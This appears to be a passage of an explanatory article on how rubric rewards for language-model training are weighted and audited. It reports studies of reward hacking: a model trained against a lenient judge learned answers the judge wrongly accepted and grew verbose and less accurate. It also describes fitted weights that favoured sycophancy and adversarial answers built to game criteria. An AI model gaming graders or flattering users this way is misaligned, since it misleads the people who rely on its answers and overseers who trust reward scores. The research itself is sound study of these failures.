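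*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a non-compensatory step. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and otherwise it is the weighted sum. Under this rule, the unsafe bicarbonate answer would get zero, but so would the safe one, because it is short and leaves out the formula, which the rubric lists as essential. Mistakes in the list of essential criteria therefore do more harm than they would under a weighted sum alone.

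Other developers change how verdicts enter the sum. Some replace each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is nearly the same.

*MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training and changed 45.2 per cent of the HealthBench criteria at least once. Two runs that used the final rubric from the start achieved only 5.0 and 20.7 per cent of the full method's gains. The best criteria apparently depend on which mistakes the system is currently making. Unlike an economist's weight, which describes a taste, a weight in this kind of rubric also directs the next stage of training.

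### What a rubric leaves out

An attribute that no criterion covers has a weight of zero. In a fitted model, leaving out an attribute can also bias the other weights. Hand-written weights avoid this bias, but training may still make the missing attribute worse to improve the listed ones, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this in a small Qwen model that they trained on medical rubrics with a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger language models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when not given it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71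 to 2.80.

The researchers suspected that the rubrics rewarded answers for what they included and rarely penalised them for what they should have left out. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the total weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. Even the pitfall criterion in the bicarbonate rubric penalises an omission rather than unwanted content.

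Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, the share of presence criteria met correlated with length at 0.53, while the share of other criteria met did not correlate with it. Answers that met more presence criteria also made more factual claims and more wrong ones, but the proportion of wrong claims was no higher. The longer answers therefore seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. Longer answers can receive more reward here even though no criterion measures length, much as they can under a fitted reward model when longer answers tend to be better.

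Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and suggest changing the weights to test whether the imbalance causes the decline. The comparison without a rubric favours the untrained model, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. On HealthBench, where presence criteria carry 76.1 per cent of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. But the same trained model was answering different questions, so the smaller drop does not show that training on a more balanced rubric would work better.

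Adding penalties is hard because a rubric author can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could mislead. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers more, but requires the judge to check every claim, which human annotators often fail to do.

Errors by the judge make matters worse, because during training the model learns to produce the answers on which the judge errs in its favour. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the model with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge. Among medical criteria that this judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent over training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. In about a third of the errors across all runs, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example.

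### One quality, two criteria

The bicarbonate rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula and 3 for showing the steps. These criteria overlap heavily, so the calculation can earn 8 of the 22 points, while the safe dose earns 5. *ExecRubrics* (2026) identifies the assumption behind this problem, that criteria contribute independently to the score.

Fitting the weights to comparisons would largely prevent double counting. If two attributes always occur together, the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights, so listing a quality twice splits its weight and leaves the reward unchanged. When rubric writers assign points to each criterion separately, every duplicate adds to the total.

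Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria as indicators of one underlying quality, like questions in an exam. In the standard model of this type, an answer of quality q meets a criterion with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The best evidence about q is then the sum of a over the criteria met. This is still a weighted sum, but each weight reflects how informative a criterion is, and not how important its author considered it. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the method improved results by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points over ordinary rubric training.

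This approach does not prevent double counting, because the standard model assumes that criteria are independent once quality is known. When two criteria are near-copies, their agreement can make both look like unusually good indicators of quality and lead the model to give them more weight. A single measure of quality also poorly describes a rubric that covers both medical accuracy and kindness.

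In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) checked for overlap directly by estimating how many separate dimensions a rubric measures. They compared six methods of producing general-purpose rubrics, and none was best on every test of quality.

### Stated weights and implied weights

When physicians assign points, they state how much each criterion matters, but their choices between whole answers might imply different weights. Valuation surveys give reason to expect this difference, since travellers who say they ignored an attribute often still respond to it when choosing.

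Annotators of chatbot answers also explain their choices imperfectly. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified the features on which two answers differed most and compared them with annotators' written reasons for 5,000 choices. The reason matched at least one of about four such features in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random features. The stated reasons are therefore informative, but many matched none of the main differences the method found, some because they were too brief to match anything.

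A similar gap appears in language models. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria. They asked three other language models to rank answers according to the constitution, then fitted weights on 89 of the criteria to each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the fitted weight on sycophancy was negative only for GPT-OSS. It was close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma.

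A developer could run the same test on physicians by having those who write the points also compare pairs of answers, then fitting weights to their choices. If the fitted weights differed from the written ones, the difference would not show which are better. The choices may reveal a priority that the physicians forgot to write down, or a confident tone may have influenced them in a way they would not want to reward.

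### Recovering criteria from preference data

Movva and colleagues developed their method to find out what a preference dataset rewards without deciding in advance what to look for. It has three steps:

1. A small network learns 32 features that describe how the two answers in a pair differ, using about four of them for any one pair.
2. A language model looks at examples of each feature and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis".
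3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, with the difference in length held constant.

The third step fits the binary logit again, this time with attributes found by a machine. Across seven datasets, these attributes captured about two thirds of a neural reward model's improvement over guessing. They also revealed contradictions between datasets. HH-RLHF annotators preferred answers that deflected violent or illegal requests, while in Chatbot Arena a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

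Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, similarly compress a set of comparisons into written principles and use them to detect annotators' biases.

Such methods could help audit a rubric. If an attribute has a large effect on choices but no criterion in the rubric, it may have been omitted by mistake. A criterion whose sign is the opposite of the attribute's estimated effect is also worth rechecking. Many differences will be deliberate, though. In comparisons from Reddit, for example, the largest positive weight that *Dataset Featurization* found was 0.217, for conveying surprise, which few people would add to a medical rubric.

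The audit probably also can't show that a rubric undervalues accuracy, the most worrying omission, though it can show that a rubric undervalues directness or formatting. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their features are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Like any analysis of comparisons, the audit can't detect a preference about something that never varied between the answers.

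Roy and colleagues use preference data to select criteria, keeping one only if the answers people preferred tend to score higher on it. This raised a judge's accuracy in predicting choices from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent. They also test each criterion by having a language model write answers meant to score well on it while violating its intention. Rewriting the criteria reduced the success rate of these attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Both checks are useful because a criterion that predicts ordinary choices well may still be easy to exploit.

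### What visible weights allow

The main advantage of a rubric is that people can read and change its weights. Gaebler and colleagues saw the positive weight on sycophancy and replaced it with a penalty, whereas in a neural reward model the same tendency would be spread over thousands of unnamed numbers. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for kinds of text not in the training data.

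A short list of attributes can also keep a bias out of the reward, although omitting an attribute is usually a defect in a choice model. The researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Neural reward models passed the bias on to the trained systems, but rubric rewards mostly did not. The rubric had a criterion for whether an answer treated people differently by gender, but none for which gender it favoured, so the reward could not directly represent the stereotype.

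Changing one weight can change more than one behaviour. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, the trained models also gave more harmful answers to dangerous requests. Their method picks the best answer from a fixed set and trains the model to imitate it, so the model has fewer opportunities to exploit mistakes in the reward than in most rubric training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can miss a displaced bias, and their proof also covers rubric scores. They recommend checking a corrected reward by optimising it from at least two different starting models. Someone who changes the points in a rubric by hand needs the same checks, because reading the weights shows what the reward favours but not how a system will earn it.
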